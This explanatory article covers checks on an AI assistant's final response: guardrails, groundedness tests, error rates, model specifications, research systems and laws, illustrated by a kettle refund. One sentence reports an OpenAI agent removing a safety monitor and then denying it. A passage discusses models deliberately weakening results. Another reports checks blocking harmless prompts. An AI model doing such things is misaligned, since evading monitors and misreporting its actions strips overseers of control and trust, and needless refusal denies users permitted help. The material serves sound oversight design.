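# Checking an AI assistant's final response before the user sees it

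## The final response and the checks that can be placed before it

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. Its main component is a large language model, which is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text piece by piece. The text is nearly always fluent, but it can still be false, break a rule of the company that runs the assistant, or miss what the user wanted. Companies therefore often check the model's final response before the user sees it. They usually do this with software, which can be a list of forbidden words, a safety classifier (a model that scores text for breaches of a safety policy), or a judge model (a language model that grades the answer). Occasionally, a person checks the response.

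### One request, from message to screen

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop: "The kettle in order 123 arrived broken. Can I have my money back, and when will I get it?" The shop's system sends the model this message along with standing instructions, descriptions of the software that the model can use, and any earlier conversation. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes every session as beginning this way.

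Many current models first write out some reasoning, which the customer normally does not see. The model then makes a tool call, which is a request to run a piece of software, in this case to look up order 123. The shop's system runs the look-up and returns the result, which shows that the order was for one $40 kettle and is still within the return period. The model makes a second tool call, to the refund software. Unlike the look-up, this call has a side effect, meaning a change outside the conversation, because it starts a $40 refund to the customer's card. The refund software returns a confirmation, and the model writes, "We refunded $40 to your card today. It should arrive within five working days."

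The final response contains no tool call, which is how the system recognises the end. In OpenAI's *Running agents* guide, the cycle likewise continues until the model answers without calling another tool. Anthropic also labels each output, using "tool_use" when the model needs a tool run and "end_turn" when it has finished on its own. Another label marks output cut off by a length limit, so the last message isn't always complete.

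The final response is the message that ends the assistant's turn and goes to the user. Everything the system produces before it (reasoning, searches, tool calls, notes, drafts) is an intermediate step. A final response may follow many such steps. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a user asks the model to fix some failing software tests. Over three rounds of tool calls, the model runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again. It then reports in one sentence that it has fixed the bug and all three tests pass. A user who reads only that sentence relies on it to know what happened in the earlier steps.

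A release check is any test of a final response that can stop, change, label or delay it. The kettle message is still a draft until it has passed. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models to other companies through a service called Amazon Bedrock, which runs its checks in a typical order. It tests the user's message first and, if that passes, the model's response. According to AWS, the application then receives the response unaltered, the response with private details masked, or a preset message in its place.

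A release check is easy to confuse with the model's own refusal or with approval of an action. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes between the model declining in ordinary text and a separate classifier intervening. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an "output guardrail" validates or redacts the final output, while a separate mechanism pauses the assistant before an action such as cancelling an order until the action is approved or rejected. In the kettle customer's case, the release check runs on the message after the refund has gone out, so stopping the message does not bring the money back.

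Many chat assistants stream their responses, displaying text as the model produces it, so the user sees part of the draft before there is a whole draft to check. OpenAI advises developers to wait for the stream to finish before they treat a run as settled, but by then the user has already been reading the text. AWS acknowledges in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* that a user can receive an entire irrelevant answer before it is marked as irrelevant. Some checks run on the stream itself. Anthropic's classifiers can stop a Claude response partway, and OpenAI, describing the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, mentions scanning certain conversations to block unsafe output in real time.

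### Good, permitted, true

Three separate questions apply to the first half of the shop's reply, "We refunded $40 to your card today." The first is whether it is a good response, meaning complete, in line with the instructions and well formed. The second is whether it is permitted under the safety policy, the privacy rules and the law that apply to the shop. The third is whether it is true. The sentence can pass on any two of these and fail on the other.

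A reply saying that a refund has been paid can be incomplete, forbidden or false, and each fault can occur without the other two. If the refund went through and the account holder also asked when the money would arrive, the reply is true and permitted, but it isn't good because it leaves that out. If the refund went through but the person asking is a neighbour who happens to know the order number, and who asks only whether the shop has paid, the reply is complete and true, but it breaks the shop's rule against discussing payments with anyone but the account holder. If the account holder asks only that question but the refund software returned an error, the reply is complete and breaks no privacy rule, but it is false.

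The reply's wording was the same in all three cases, so a check that receives only the reply can't tell them apart. It needs the customer's question to catch the first fault, the customer's identity and the shop's rule for the second, and the result of the tool call for the third.

Commercial products bundle tests of all three kinds. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists filters for hateful, sexual or violent content, for private data, for particular words, and for topics the customer company has ruled out, so a bank can block responses that give illegal investment advice. These filters all check whether a response is permitted. The product also tests whether a response is relevant, which is one part of being good. In AWS's example, a user asks "What is the capital of Japan?" and is told that London is the capital of the UK, which is correct but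 doesn't answer the question.

One of the product's two remaining tests compares the response with a source text, and the other compares it with a set of logical rules that the company has written down. Both test truth only indirectly, because neither can check the response against the world itself.

### Groundedness and factual accuracy

A response is grounded if the documents or tool results that the system received support it. It is factually accurate if it is true of the world, whatever those documents contain. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, notes that an answer can be correct without being supported, or supported but false. Karpowicz also explains why vendors test for groundedness when users want accuracy. Checking groundedness requires only the answer and the evidence, while checking accuracy requires information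 from outside the model.

In the kettle reply, "within five working days" is grounded but false if the shop's help page gives that time for refunds, but the payment company moved to ten working days last month and nobody updated the page. If the help page has nothing about timing and the model produced that figure from its training, the claim is ungrounded, though it may well be right.

The value of checking an answer against a source text depends on the source being accurate and up to date. *Groundedness detection*, Microsoft's guide to a similar service, gives an example in which a user asks for the current interest rate and the assistant answers 5%. The source text reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service flags the answer and, with its optional correction feature on, rewrites it as "The interest rate is 4.5%," which omits the date. If the rate has since risen to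 5%, the check has replaced a true answer with an outdated one and removed the only clue that it was outdated. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and current.

Groundedness is also a matter of degree, and strict tests flag much that no user would object to. In the stricter of AWS's two settings, anything the source does not state lowers the score, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. An answer can also be ungrounded even if its figures appear in the source. In AWS's example, a bank's fee list has a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments. An answer that gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge is ungrounded because it attaches the number to the wrong fee.

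The distinction also matters when reading test results. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), which deals with questions about geography, points out that a test of correctness alone cannot distinguish a model that used the text it was given from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

### What can follow a failed check

The bluntest option is to block the whole answer, including any part that was fine, and show the user a preset message. This can be worse when the assistant has already caused a side effect: the kettle customer would have $40 on the way but see only a message that the assistant cannot help. A block can also affect later turns, and Anthropic warns developers that a conversation will keep getting refusals until they remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the first one.

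Redaction removes the offending part of an answer and keeps the rest. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes replacing private details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, which does little harm unless the user needed the email address. Removing doubtful claims is riskier. Guardrails AI makes a software library for validating model output, and its *Error and Remediation* describes a validator that deletes any sentence it estimates to be unsupported. The remaining text may read as a complete answer even when a step or condition is missing from the middle.

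A system can also regenerate the response. The Guardrails AI library sends the model a new prompt that includes the criterion its first attempt failed. This makes the user wait longer, and the library doesn't offer it with streaming, because the user has already seen the text by the time the check fails. Anthropic offers a variant in which a different model takes over. *Refusals and fallback* notes that when the first model's attempt fails before any output, the wait for the first words includes that failed attempt. In Anthropic's own apps, the replacement is a less capable model. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label on the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The conversation then stays with the less capable model until the user switches back.

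Adding a warning is gentler because the user keeps the full answer. But the user then has to judge that answer, which is hard for someone who asked because they didn't know. People also learn to skip warnings if too many sound answers carry them.

An assistant can also abstain, which means responding that it does not know or cannot answer. Unlike a block, an abstention is an answer of sorts, and it can include more or less of the relevant information the system has. Karpowicz gives the example of a model asked about the outcome of talks between two countries when it has information about the talks and their aim but not about how they ended. Replying "I don't have information about the outcome" is honest but leaves out something useful. The model could instead reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that the outcome is unknown. This is also honest and tells the user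 more, though Karpowicz concedes that it may irritate people who wanted a decisive answer.

Last, the system can pass the matter to a person. The user then waits, perhaps until the next working day, and a stranger reads the conversation. Human attention is also limited. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action of an assistant to human review produces "rubber-stamp approvals". That advice concerns actions such as payments, but a reviewer with a thousand draft messages to check would presumably also approve them without reading carefully.

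### False alarms, misses and the base rate

These drawbacks all affect users with sound answers as well as users with faulty ones, because every check makes mistakes. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses that a check flags, and the miss rate is the share of faulty responses that it lets through. These rates have different denominators, so a check can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a check that flags nothing has a false alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%.

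Most automatic checks produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the check flags a response. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also stops more good answers, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both missed faults and wrongly stopped answers requires a better check. Some products reverse the scale. AWS, for example, scores how well grounded a response is, so a threshold of 0.7 blocks everything that scores below 0.7, and raising the threshold makes the check stricter. AWS does not allow a threshold of 1 because it would block all content.

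The base rate is the share of responses that are faulty before any check runs, and it has a surprisingly large effect on what a flag means. Take an invented check with a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, and run it on 10,000 responses of which 1% are faulty. It catches 90 of the 100 faulty ones. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Of 585 flags, about 15% are right. Now run the same check on an assistant that gets 20% of its answers wrong. It catches 1,800 faulty responses and flags 400 good ones, and about 82% of the flags are right. In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

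*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

So as an assistant improves, more and more of the flags land on good answers, even though the check itself has not changed.

A company can measure this on its own traffic before the check affects any user. AWS's "detect mode" records what a check would have flagged but takes no action, so developers can review the false alarms and misses and make adjustments. The right threshold depends on what happens after a response is flagged. With the invented check at a 1% base rate, 495 customers with good answers would either see a needless warning label or not get the answer at all. A shop might reasonably accept the needless labels but not the lost answers.

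## What a final response should satisfy: specifications, product documentation and rules

A check's error rates depend on what counts as a faulty response, which several groups help define. Companies that train models publish descriptions of how those models should answer, developers who build systems around a model choose tests for its drafts, and legislators add legal duties. Their documents are good evidence of what people want from an assistant, but much weaker evidence of how assistants behave.

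### What OpenAI asks of a response

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". The first version came out in May 2024, and the version of 29 October 2026 is the eighth, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news article that compares it with the previous version. OpenAI trains its models towards the Spec but acknowledged in both 2025 and 2026 that they do not yet fully reflect it. Most of the Spec consists of instructions to the model rather than to anyone checking its work, but a checker could look for much of what OpenAI asks in the finished response.

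The first requirement is to follow instructions, which is difficult when they conflict. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Next are the rules OpenAI sets for a particular product or age group, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Guidelines rank last and are defaults that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Text from tools or quoted documents has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some.

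A checker has to do the same sorting. Suppose the kettle shop has told the model never to promise a refund date, and a customer asks for one. A reply without a date is correct, but a judge model given the customer's question but not the shop's instruction would mark it as incomplete. The case is different when the assistant is unable to do what the customer asks. If the customer also wants a phone call and the assistant can't make one, OpenAI wants the assistant to say so explicitly and then handle the rest of the request.

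Format matters most when a program will process the response. Some developers feed the model's output straight into their own software, and OpenAI notes that such output typically has to follow a precise format. A misplaced friendly sentence that a person would hardly notice can break the program. For human readers, OpenAI once gave default guidance on form, from bullet points to voice conversations. It retired most of this guidance in October 2026, so a checker now has to judge form mainly by what the developer or user asked for.

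The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on intent. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand what people want in situations that no instruction covers. 日本時事新聞 describes one of the new examples, in which a user who once told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model violates the spec if it places the order without comment, which ignores the earlier request, or if it flatly refuses, which makes too much of that request. It should ask whether the user means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding. A checker who had not seen the earlier request would have no reason to object if the model simply placed the order.

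Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This limits the Spec's usefulness as a test, because these examples settle cases that a reasonable checker would probably have got right anyway.

Memory of past conversations also gives the model new ways to reveal private facts. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports an example in which a user confides a pregnancy to ChatGPT in one conversation and, in another, asks it to write to colleagues about a change of restaurant. The message must leave out the pregnancy. A filter that looks for phone numbers and card details would not catch a message that mentioned it.

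The model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It has to separate what the user said from what it inferred, and it must not make unsupported claims about what it has stored, deleted or forgotten. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) says the model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. The August 2026 version of the Model Spec had already clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises in a question, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention a new section in that version called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

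OpenAI also wants the model to limit the side effects of its actions and to report them. The model needs explicit, specific permission for side effects that burden the user well beyond what the request implies. In October 2026 OpenAI moved this principle from the root level to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it made no practical difference according to an AI model he consulted. The change slightly complicates a checker's work, because the user may now have asked the model not to mention a side effect. Behaviour can fall far short of the document. Constantin recalls that, in the week before the new version, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

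### Anthropic's constitution, and revising a draft

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz writes that it emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI's document contains principles and rules of action. Still, some of the constitution's guidance on the final response is quite concrete. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must not present a deliberately weakened result as its best effort. It should also tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

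The rule about weakened results is very hard to check, because a deliberately weakened response looks the same as an honest attempt by a less able model. A checker would need the model's reasoning, or a second attempt at the same task, to have much chance of telling them apart.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a training method in which a model writes a response, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten versions so that its first drafts need less correction. Running the same loop on a live answer is a different procedure, and if the same model writes and criticises the answer, the critic may well repeat the writer's mistakes.

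### The list of checks

The two companies' documents together give eight checks. The last column shows what a checker needs to have besides the response.

| A final response should | Where the requirement comes from | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions that apply | OpenAI, Model Spec of October 2025; intent as well as wording in the October 2026 version | The developer's and user's instructions, ranked |
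| Deal with every part of the request, or admit which part it can't | The same October 2025 version; Anthropic's constitution | The full request |
| Have a valid format | The October 2025 version, on output that software reads | A definition of the format |
| Keep private information private | The October 2026 version, in the example from Loupia | Who will read the response, and where each fact came from |
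| Respect the safety policy | The root and system rules in both versions | The policy |
| Make only supported claims | The October 2026 version, on what the model stored or deleted; the October 2025 version, on avoiding factual errors | Documents, tool results or outside facts |
| State its uncertainty | The October 2026 version, as Newsroom America summarises it; Anthropic's constitution | Some estimate of how likely each claim is to be right |
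| Report actions truthfully | The October 2026 version, on side effects; Anthropic's constitution | The record of tool calls |

Uncertainty differs from the other items in the last column, which the system has or a developer could write down, at least in principle. The checker has to estimate the probability that a claim is right, then compare that estimate with how confident the wording sounds.

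### Judging the response rather than the request

A company can apply a safety policy to the user's request or to the model's answer. Until 2025, OpenAI mostly trained its models to decide from the request whether to comply in full or refuse. This works badly for questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's example was a request for the electrical details of igniting a firework, which the organiser of a display needs and somebody building a bomb could use. The model has to either accept the stated purpose and give all the details, or refuse and give the organiser nothing.

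OpenAI introduced a training method it calls safe-completion with GPT-5 in August 2025, and described it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Training now scores the response on two measures. The first, *s*, is how safe the response is under the policy, and it falls further for more serious breaches. The second, *h*, is how much the response helps, either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. The reward is the product, *h* × *s*, so a response that is entirely unsafe or entirely unhelpful gets no reward. The organiser of the display can therefore get general safety guidance and a pointer to the manufacturer's instructions without the exact electrical values.

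By October 2025 the Model Spec listed safe completion alongside refusal as a way to handle categories of request that the model should not simply obey. OpenAI reported that the method made answers safer on questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Safe completion is a training method, so it changes the drafts that a release check receives. A release check can also apply the principle itself, because it reads the draft and can pass a careful answer to an alarming question. A filter on the user's message can't do this because it runs before there is an answer.

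### SAFESHIELD: four checks before release

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, describe a complete release stage in a system for small language models, the kind that an organisation can run on its own machines. The system makes four decisions for each message: whether to accept it, how to handle it, whether there is a good enough source text to base an answer on, and whether to release the answer. The last decision draws on four checks:

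1. The response filter screens the text for harmful or forbidden material that got past the earlier decisions.
2. The semantic check looks for harmful meaning that explicit rules may have missed because the wording is innocuous.
3. The consistency check has the model answer again several times with different random settings and compares the answers. If they disagree in meaning, the system treats the response as unstable and possibly invented.
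4. The faithfulness check runs only if the system found a suitable source text. The same small model judges whether that text supports the response.

The system either releases the response or blocks it and sends the user a safe replacement text. It records each decision, including releases, with the rule and the evidence behind it.

The first two checks would find nothing wrong with the kettle reply. The third would probably detect if the model gave a different number of working days each time, and the fourth would compare the number with the shop's help page. None would check whether the refund went through. Zhou and colleagues designed the system for single questions answered from documents, where the assistant takes no actions that it could misreport. The release stage covers two of the eight checks in the list fairly directly, safety policy and supported claims. Its consistency check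 gives a hint of uncertainty, but the user never sees it.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues give good reason to show a release check the evidence that the model had. They ran the full system on 200 questions with source texts, then ran a version that hid the source text from the release stage only. The release stage made the right decision 96.0% of the time with the text and 69.5% without it. Without the text, it blocked 34.0% of responses, up from 5.5%. The released answers were about equally faithful in both versions, so hiding the text mainly kept good answers from reaching users.

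It is less clear whether the release stage adds safety. Of 400 harmful prompts, 0.25% got an unsafe response from the full system, and the rate was the same without the release stage because the check on incoming messages had already stopped nearly everything. Without that check, the rate was 6.75% with the release stage and 16.5% without it, so the release stage does help when harmful prompts get through. On the team's own set of 600 test cases, the system did well on questions likely to make a model invent facts (102 of 105 correct) and much worse on judging whether an output was acceptable (84 of 120). The recurring failures included comparisons between protected groups and claims with a pseudoscientific framing, which require a judgement about values.

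The checks also cause false alarms. In another test, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the checks on input and output together blocked 88.0% of the harmful prompts and 10.5% of the harmless ones. By the base-rate formula, if 1% of real messages were harmful, only about 8% of the blocked messages would be harmful. Without the checks, the model itself refused 69.0% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones.

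### A classroom assistant with a check for relevance to the moment

*A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human–AI cocreation* (Ul Haq, 2026) proposes a release stage for an assistant that supports groups of school pupils in creative projects, where the main danger is that it does their thinking for them. A teacher first approves a specification for each activity, which records what the pupils must produce and decide themselves and what kinds of help the model may give. The model then writes a draft and labels the kind of help it is meant to be, after which there are four tests.

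The mechanical form check confirms that the label names a permitted kind of help and that the draft has the required language and structure. For the function check, a separate judge model compares the draft with the work reserved for the pupils. It looks for problems such as content the pupils should have created, decisions they should have made, and a premature verdict that they have done enough. It also checks whether the draft gives the help named on its label. After a safety screen, the software finally confirms that the group is still on the same activity and that the entries the draft refers to haven't changed.

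In one of Ul Haq's constructed examples, two draft responses have the same form but different functions. A group of pupils is brainstorming ways to save energy at school. In the first draft, the assistant asks what kinds of ideas they have listed so far and what else they might explore. In the second, it asks why they don't add a school-wide competition and make that their main direction. Both drafts are questions, so both could pass a check on form, but the second should fail the function check because it supplies an idea and chooses the group's focus.

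The currency check covers a fault missing from the companies' documents as listed above. A correct draft can become outdated before it reaches the user. For example, if a group moves from brainstorming to choosing between its ideas while the checks run, the system discards a prompt for more ideas. The kettle shop could have the same problem if a payment fails in the seconds between the tool call and the release of the message.

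If a draft fails the check or the judgement is uncertain, the system withholds it and may let the model try again, telling the model only the broad category of failure. If no draft is acceptable, a pupil who asked for help gets an approved standard reply or a referral to the teacher. If the pupil didn't ask for help, the system shows nothing.

Ul Haq acknowledges that nobody has built or tested the complete system. The judge may share the errors of the model that wrote the draft. Before any classroom use, people would have to label sample responses to measure how often the judge accepts a violation and how often it rejects acceptable help. Even then, passing the checks "does not establish that a response is useful to learners". A system that refused every request might satisfy all the prohibitions without teaching anyone anything. Refusing every request might also satisfy any other list made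 up mainly of prohibitions, including most safety policies, which is why OpenAI's reward multiplies safety by helpfulness.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI output tend to name a harm to prevent or require a label, and let the company decide how to comply. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which are systems that offer human-like conversation and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it doesn't cover the kettle shop's assistant. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also take reasonable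 measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

This comes close to requiring a release check, since operators must prevent certain content from reaching the user. But the law doesn't set an acceptable miss rate or specify a method. An operator might rely on training, screening the user's messages, a classifier that checks each response, or all three. Users who suffer injury from a violation can sue, which gives operators a reason to care how well the protocol works.

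China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, require providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Human reviewers assess the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The two refusal thresholds limit misses and false alarms for the service as a whole, not for any one check. A 2025 national standard builds on this document.

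A service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still meet the 90% requirement. For individual responses, the relevant duty comes from China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which require a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty begins when the provider discovers the content, which may be after a user has read the response.

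Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be effective and reliable as far as is technically feasible, and tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

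A provenance mark of this kind doesn't show whether the text is accurate, because the provider applies it to true and false statements alike. One way to mark text is to slightly bias the model's word choices so that a program can later detect the pattern. "We refunded $40 to your card today" would carry the same pattern whether the refund software had confirmed the payment or returned an error. A missing mark doesn't show whether the text is accurate either, since people also write false things.

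## How the final message differs from the steps before it: evidence from system design

The Model Spec and similar documents mostly describe the answer that a user should get. An agent is an assistant that works through a task with a series of tool calls, and its developer also has to decide which of the steps before that answer to check. Product guides and recent research systems are good evidence of where engineers put checks and why, but only some include measurements of how well the placement works.

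### Four differences

| | Who reads it | Can it still be corrected? | Does it have side effects? | What could catch an error next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Usually only the model | Yes, until the model acts on it | No | Later reasoning, a tool result or a release check |
| Tool call that only reads | The model and the tool | Yes, by reading again | Normally not | The same |
| Tool call that changes something | The tool, and whoever owns the record or account | Only through another action, if at all | Yes | A look at the changed record, or a complaint |
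| Final response | The user, or a program that receives it | Only before release | Not directly, but the user may act on it | The user |

The last column explains much of the attention that the final response gets. If the model misreads an order number in its reasoning, the look-up will often return an error or another customer's order, and the model can correct itself. After the final response is sent, only the user can notice a mistake, and the customer in the kettle example can't look inside the refund software.

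Later steps catch an earlier error only if something makes it visible. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes software for agents that operate a desktop computer. After each successful action, the software returns a new picture of the window so the model can check the result before taking the next step. It also returns a mark confirming that the action was carried out as requested, but this doesn't mean the action achieved what the model intended, since a click can land where the model aimed and still be on the wrong button.

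### Three channels in OpenAI's harmony format

OpenAI's gpt-oss models separate what they write for the user from the rest of their output. They use a format called harmony, which has three channels (OpenAI, 2025). The final channel holds messages for the user. The analysis channel holds the model's reasoning and most calls to built-in tools, such as a web browser. The commentary channel holds calls to developer-defined tools.

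OpenAI warns that messages in the analysis channel, which contain the model's reasoning, do not meet the safety standards of final messages because it did not train the reasoning to those standards. Developers should not show the reasoning to users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) adds that it may reveal the developer's instructions, such as the largest refund a shop gives without asking for a photo. In OpenAI's products, a second model summarises the reasoning for the user and blocks harmful content.

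A looser standard for reasoning seems sensible if only the model reads it, since a model may have to spell out what is dangerous about a request to decline it. But a developer then can't just run the release check on everything the model writes. The check would flag reasoning that no user would see, and a safety classifier that is accurate on finished answers may be less accurate on reasoning.

The channels don't completely separate text meant for the user from other text. The commentary channel can also hold a preamble, a short message about what the model is about to do, which OpenAI intends for the user. The shop's assistant might write "I'll refund your $40 now" before it calls the refund software. If the software then returns an error, the customer has already read a promise that the shop hasn't kept, and a check on the final channel alone would have missed it. It is safer to check any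 text that a user will see, whatever its channel.

The final response also lasts longer than the reasoning behind it. OpenAI tells developers to drop the earlier reasoning from the conversation once the model has given a final answer, although calls to the developer's own tools can stay. If the kettle customer writes again next week, the model will have its old statement about "five working days" but not the reasoning that led to it.

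### Tool calls that are as final as the last message

*Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts steps by whether they can be undone. A system can undo a mistaken look-up by deleting it from the conversation history, because the look-up didn't change the shop's database. A refund is also an intermediate step, but deleting it from the history doesn't take the money back out of the customer's bank account. The paper puts submitting a final result in the same class as changing a record, because neither can be withdrawn afterwards.

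SpecAgent saves time by treating look-ups differently from actions that change something. A small model drafts the steps and carries out look-ups immediately, but must hold the first action that would change anything. A large model then reviews the draft, accepts the steps before the first mistake and replaces the mistaken one. In one example, the small model proposes an exchange for a customer who wants a refund, and the large model substitutes the refund. Six look-ups in a row go through without review.

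On 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, SpecAgent succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the large model alone and 80.4% for the small one. It took about half as long as the large model. Reviewing the steps just before a change therefore kept nearly all of the large model's advantage over the small one on these tasks, but only 44% of it on long business workflows.

Some reads have side effects. An agent that puts a customer's name into a web search sends that name to the search company, and deleting the search from the history doesn't undo the disclosure.

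Checking an action before it runs also helps because some failures produce no error message. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls these silent failures. Suppose an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file, but someone adds a line near the top before the edit runs. The edit overwrites the wrong lines, the editing tool reports success, and the agent carries on. In Althoubi's tests, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files after a one-line shift. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced, with strict matching, failed with an error, which an agent can recover from, and never silently changed the wrong place.

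Althoubi also tested a simple checker that examines commands before they run. Over 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones with a false alarm rate of 10.0%, and it typically took less than three milliseconds. Two of its three tests, for correct syntax and for whether the named program exists, caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. The checker only tests whether a command can run as written. A similar check on the refund call could confirm that order 123 exists, but not that the kettle arrived broken.

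### Where OpenAI's toolkit places its checks

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has separate checks for messages and actions. An output guardrail runs only for the agent that produces the final output. If the shop has one agent that issues refunds and another that writes to customers, an output guardrail attached to the refund agent never runs. Similarly, checks on the user's message run only for the first agent.

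A tool guardrail runs each time an agent calls the tool it is attached to. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, it can check the call beforehand and the result afterwards. It can let the call through, reject it with an explanation or halt the run. It works only on tools the developer has defined, so OpenAI's built-in tools for operating a computer, running commands and editing files bypass it, even though they can do a lot of damage. For multi-agent workflows, OpenAI advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect."

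To require approval before a sensitive action, the developer marks the relevant tool in advance. When the model calls that tool, the agent pauses and returns the pending call with a saved copy of the run's state. The run continues from there once a person or a separate policy program has decided, even if that takes a day.

To save time, the toolkit by default starts the agent and the checks on a user's message simultaneously. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may already have run tools by the time a check fails, so a refund could go out before the request has been checked. Developers can instead make the agent wait for the checks to finish.

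Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the guide to a rival toolkit, describes checks at the same three places: the user's prompt, each tool call with its result, and the final output. The developer can block or redact content at any of them, but can hold only tool calls for approval.

A system can reject an agent's action without ending the conversation. According to OpenAI, a related library it provides rejects faulty tool calls by default but lets the agent continue and explain the problem to the user. The check therefore also gives the model the information it needs to write an honest final message.

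### A refund, check by check

Suppose the kettle shop's agent reads the returns policy, issues a refund and writes to the customer. The shop could arrange its checks like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the software confirms that the customer is the account holder. No tool runs until it has finished.
2. When the agent opens the returns policy, the software confirms that it is the current version. An agent that has opened last year's policy can just read the right one, so nobody needs to approve this step.
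3. Before the refund, the software compares the proposed call with the order. The refund must not exceed the $40 the customer paid, it must go to the same card, and there must be no earlier refund for the kettle. A refund above some limit waits for a member of staff.
4. After the refund, the software looks up the payment record to see whether the refund is there.
5. Before release, the software checks the message for private data and policy breaches, and for whether it answers both of the customer's questions. It also compares the message with the payment record, since an agent's closing claim can be wrong after its actions have finished, as *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) points out.

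The fourth check follows a design in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), where a read-only check returns "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" is included because some systems are slow to show a change. If the shop's software treated a slow payment record as a failed refund and issued it again, the customer might get $80.

Suppose the shop has only the release check, and the model mistakenly requests a refund of $400. The refund software pays it and returns a confirmation, and the model writes, "We refunded $400 to your card today." The message is true and matches the tool result, so a groundedness check against that result would pass it. A check that also received the order would detect the mistake and could block the message, but the $400 would still be on its way. To recover the extra $360, the shop would have to charge the customer's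 card, a new action with its own side effects, and the customer may well object.

If an agent has already issued a refund when its final message fails the release check, restarting the whole run may lead it to issue a second refund. The retry has to begin after the refund and rewrite only the message.

### Twenty steps with a 2% chance of error

Errors accumulate over a run, which can seem like a reason to check each step. Long runs are common. Wang and colleagues put typical tasks at 20 to 100 turns, counting messages from users and tools as well as the agent's own. If an agent takes 20 steps with a 2% chance of error at each, the chance that every step goes right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of runs contain at least one error.

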